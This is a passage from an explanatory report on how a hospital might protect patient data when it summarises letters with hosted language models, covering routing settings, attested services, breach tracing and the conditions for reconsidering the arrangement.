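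Suppose that 5% of the letters, 2,500 a year, come from psychiatry and other wards with especially sensitive records. Sorting by ward is cruder than having software judge each letter, but staff can easily check it, and letters from unlisted wards can stay inside the hospital by default. If doctors wrote these summaries themselves, at an assumed ten minutes each and $100 an hour, this would cost about $42,000 a year. A small local machine makes sense if the hospital can buy and run it for less. Dragos likewise thinks self-hosting suits most teams only for their most sensitive work, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*.

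*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) points out that choosing a route because a request is sensitive can reveal that the request is sensitive. It cites research in which an observer identified from encrypted traffic which model had answered. If the provider's log listed every patient except those from psychiatry, their absence would reveal who they were. The hospital should therefore leave patient numbers out of its requests and keep its routing records to itself.

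If the hospital uses a router for less sensitive work, it should name the permitted providers. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that, by default, the service chooses providers based on price, speed and reliability, allows backup providers, and includes providers that may store data. A customer can limit requests to listed providers, turn off backups and exclude providers that store data. The hospital should also check its account settings, because the zero data retention (ZDR) setting can still admit what OpenRouter calls "Safety Retention" endpoints if those settings allow them. Turning off training excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them. None of these settings controls where a chosen provider forwards a request.

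*Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) uses secure multi-party computation (MPC) to choose a model without showing the router the prompt. This is far less work than running the whole model under MPC, but it doesn't hide the prompt from the model's provider.

Measures work best together when they fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip can break an attested service, but it doesn't restore the names the hospital removed. If all 50,000 letters leaked, about 2,450 would contain a name the hospital missed, and details in some of the others could still identify the patient. Combining two attested services on the same make of chip would help much less, because one flaw could expose both.

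Under the assumed figures, the hospital would remove names from all its letters, send 95% of them to an attested service, and keep the rest in-house. With names removed, the direct provider might be slightly cheaper on average, but its 2% chance of exposure would exceed the hospital's 0.5% limit if that limit applied to every letter.

### When an assumption fails

The hospital should ask what it would do if each party failed. If the attested service stops, doctors can write summaries by hand for a day, but for a longer outage the hospital needs a second provider already under contract. That provider should use a different cloud and, ideally, different chips.

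If the provider leaks letters, the hospital has to work out whose they were. Cornelißen reports that Phala's November breach affected requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November. A customer could tell whether it was affected only if it knew which model and route it had used and when. The hospital should record these details for every letter, identifying the letter by an internal reference number instead of storing its text. Without this record, the hospital might have to warn all its patients.

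Some failures are gradual, so each month staff could check 200 letters for names that the software failed to remove. At the 4.9% miss rate, they should find names in about ten. If they find names in 25, something has changed, perhaps a ward's template, and the hospital should stop sending that ward's letters until it has fixed the problem.

### What reopens the decision

Monitoring after installation is among the practices that AHA (2026), the American Hospital Association, highlights in the health council's guide. It works better if the hospital settles beforehand what would make it reconsider, because people who have come to depend on a tool find reasons to keep it. Besides a yearly review, the hospital could choose these triggers:

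- Someone uses a planted secret.
- The provider adds a sub-processor, changes its retention terms or replaces the model.
- Researchers publish an attack on the chips, and the provider hasn't installed the fix within 30 days.
- A department wants to send a new kind of data, such as genetic results.
- A protective technology becomes much cheaper. If FHE ran 100 times faster, a 300-token summary that now takes 3.6 hours would take about two minutes.

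A provider that has lost the hospital's trust should have to present new evidence to regain it, as OpenRouter requires for the endpoints that lost their ZDR status.

The hospital also needs one named person, with a deputy for nights and weekends, who can stop the letters without waiting for a committee. An intruder who is copying requests as they arrive gets every letter the hospital sends while it decides what to do.
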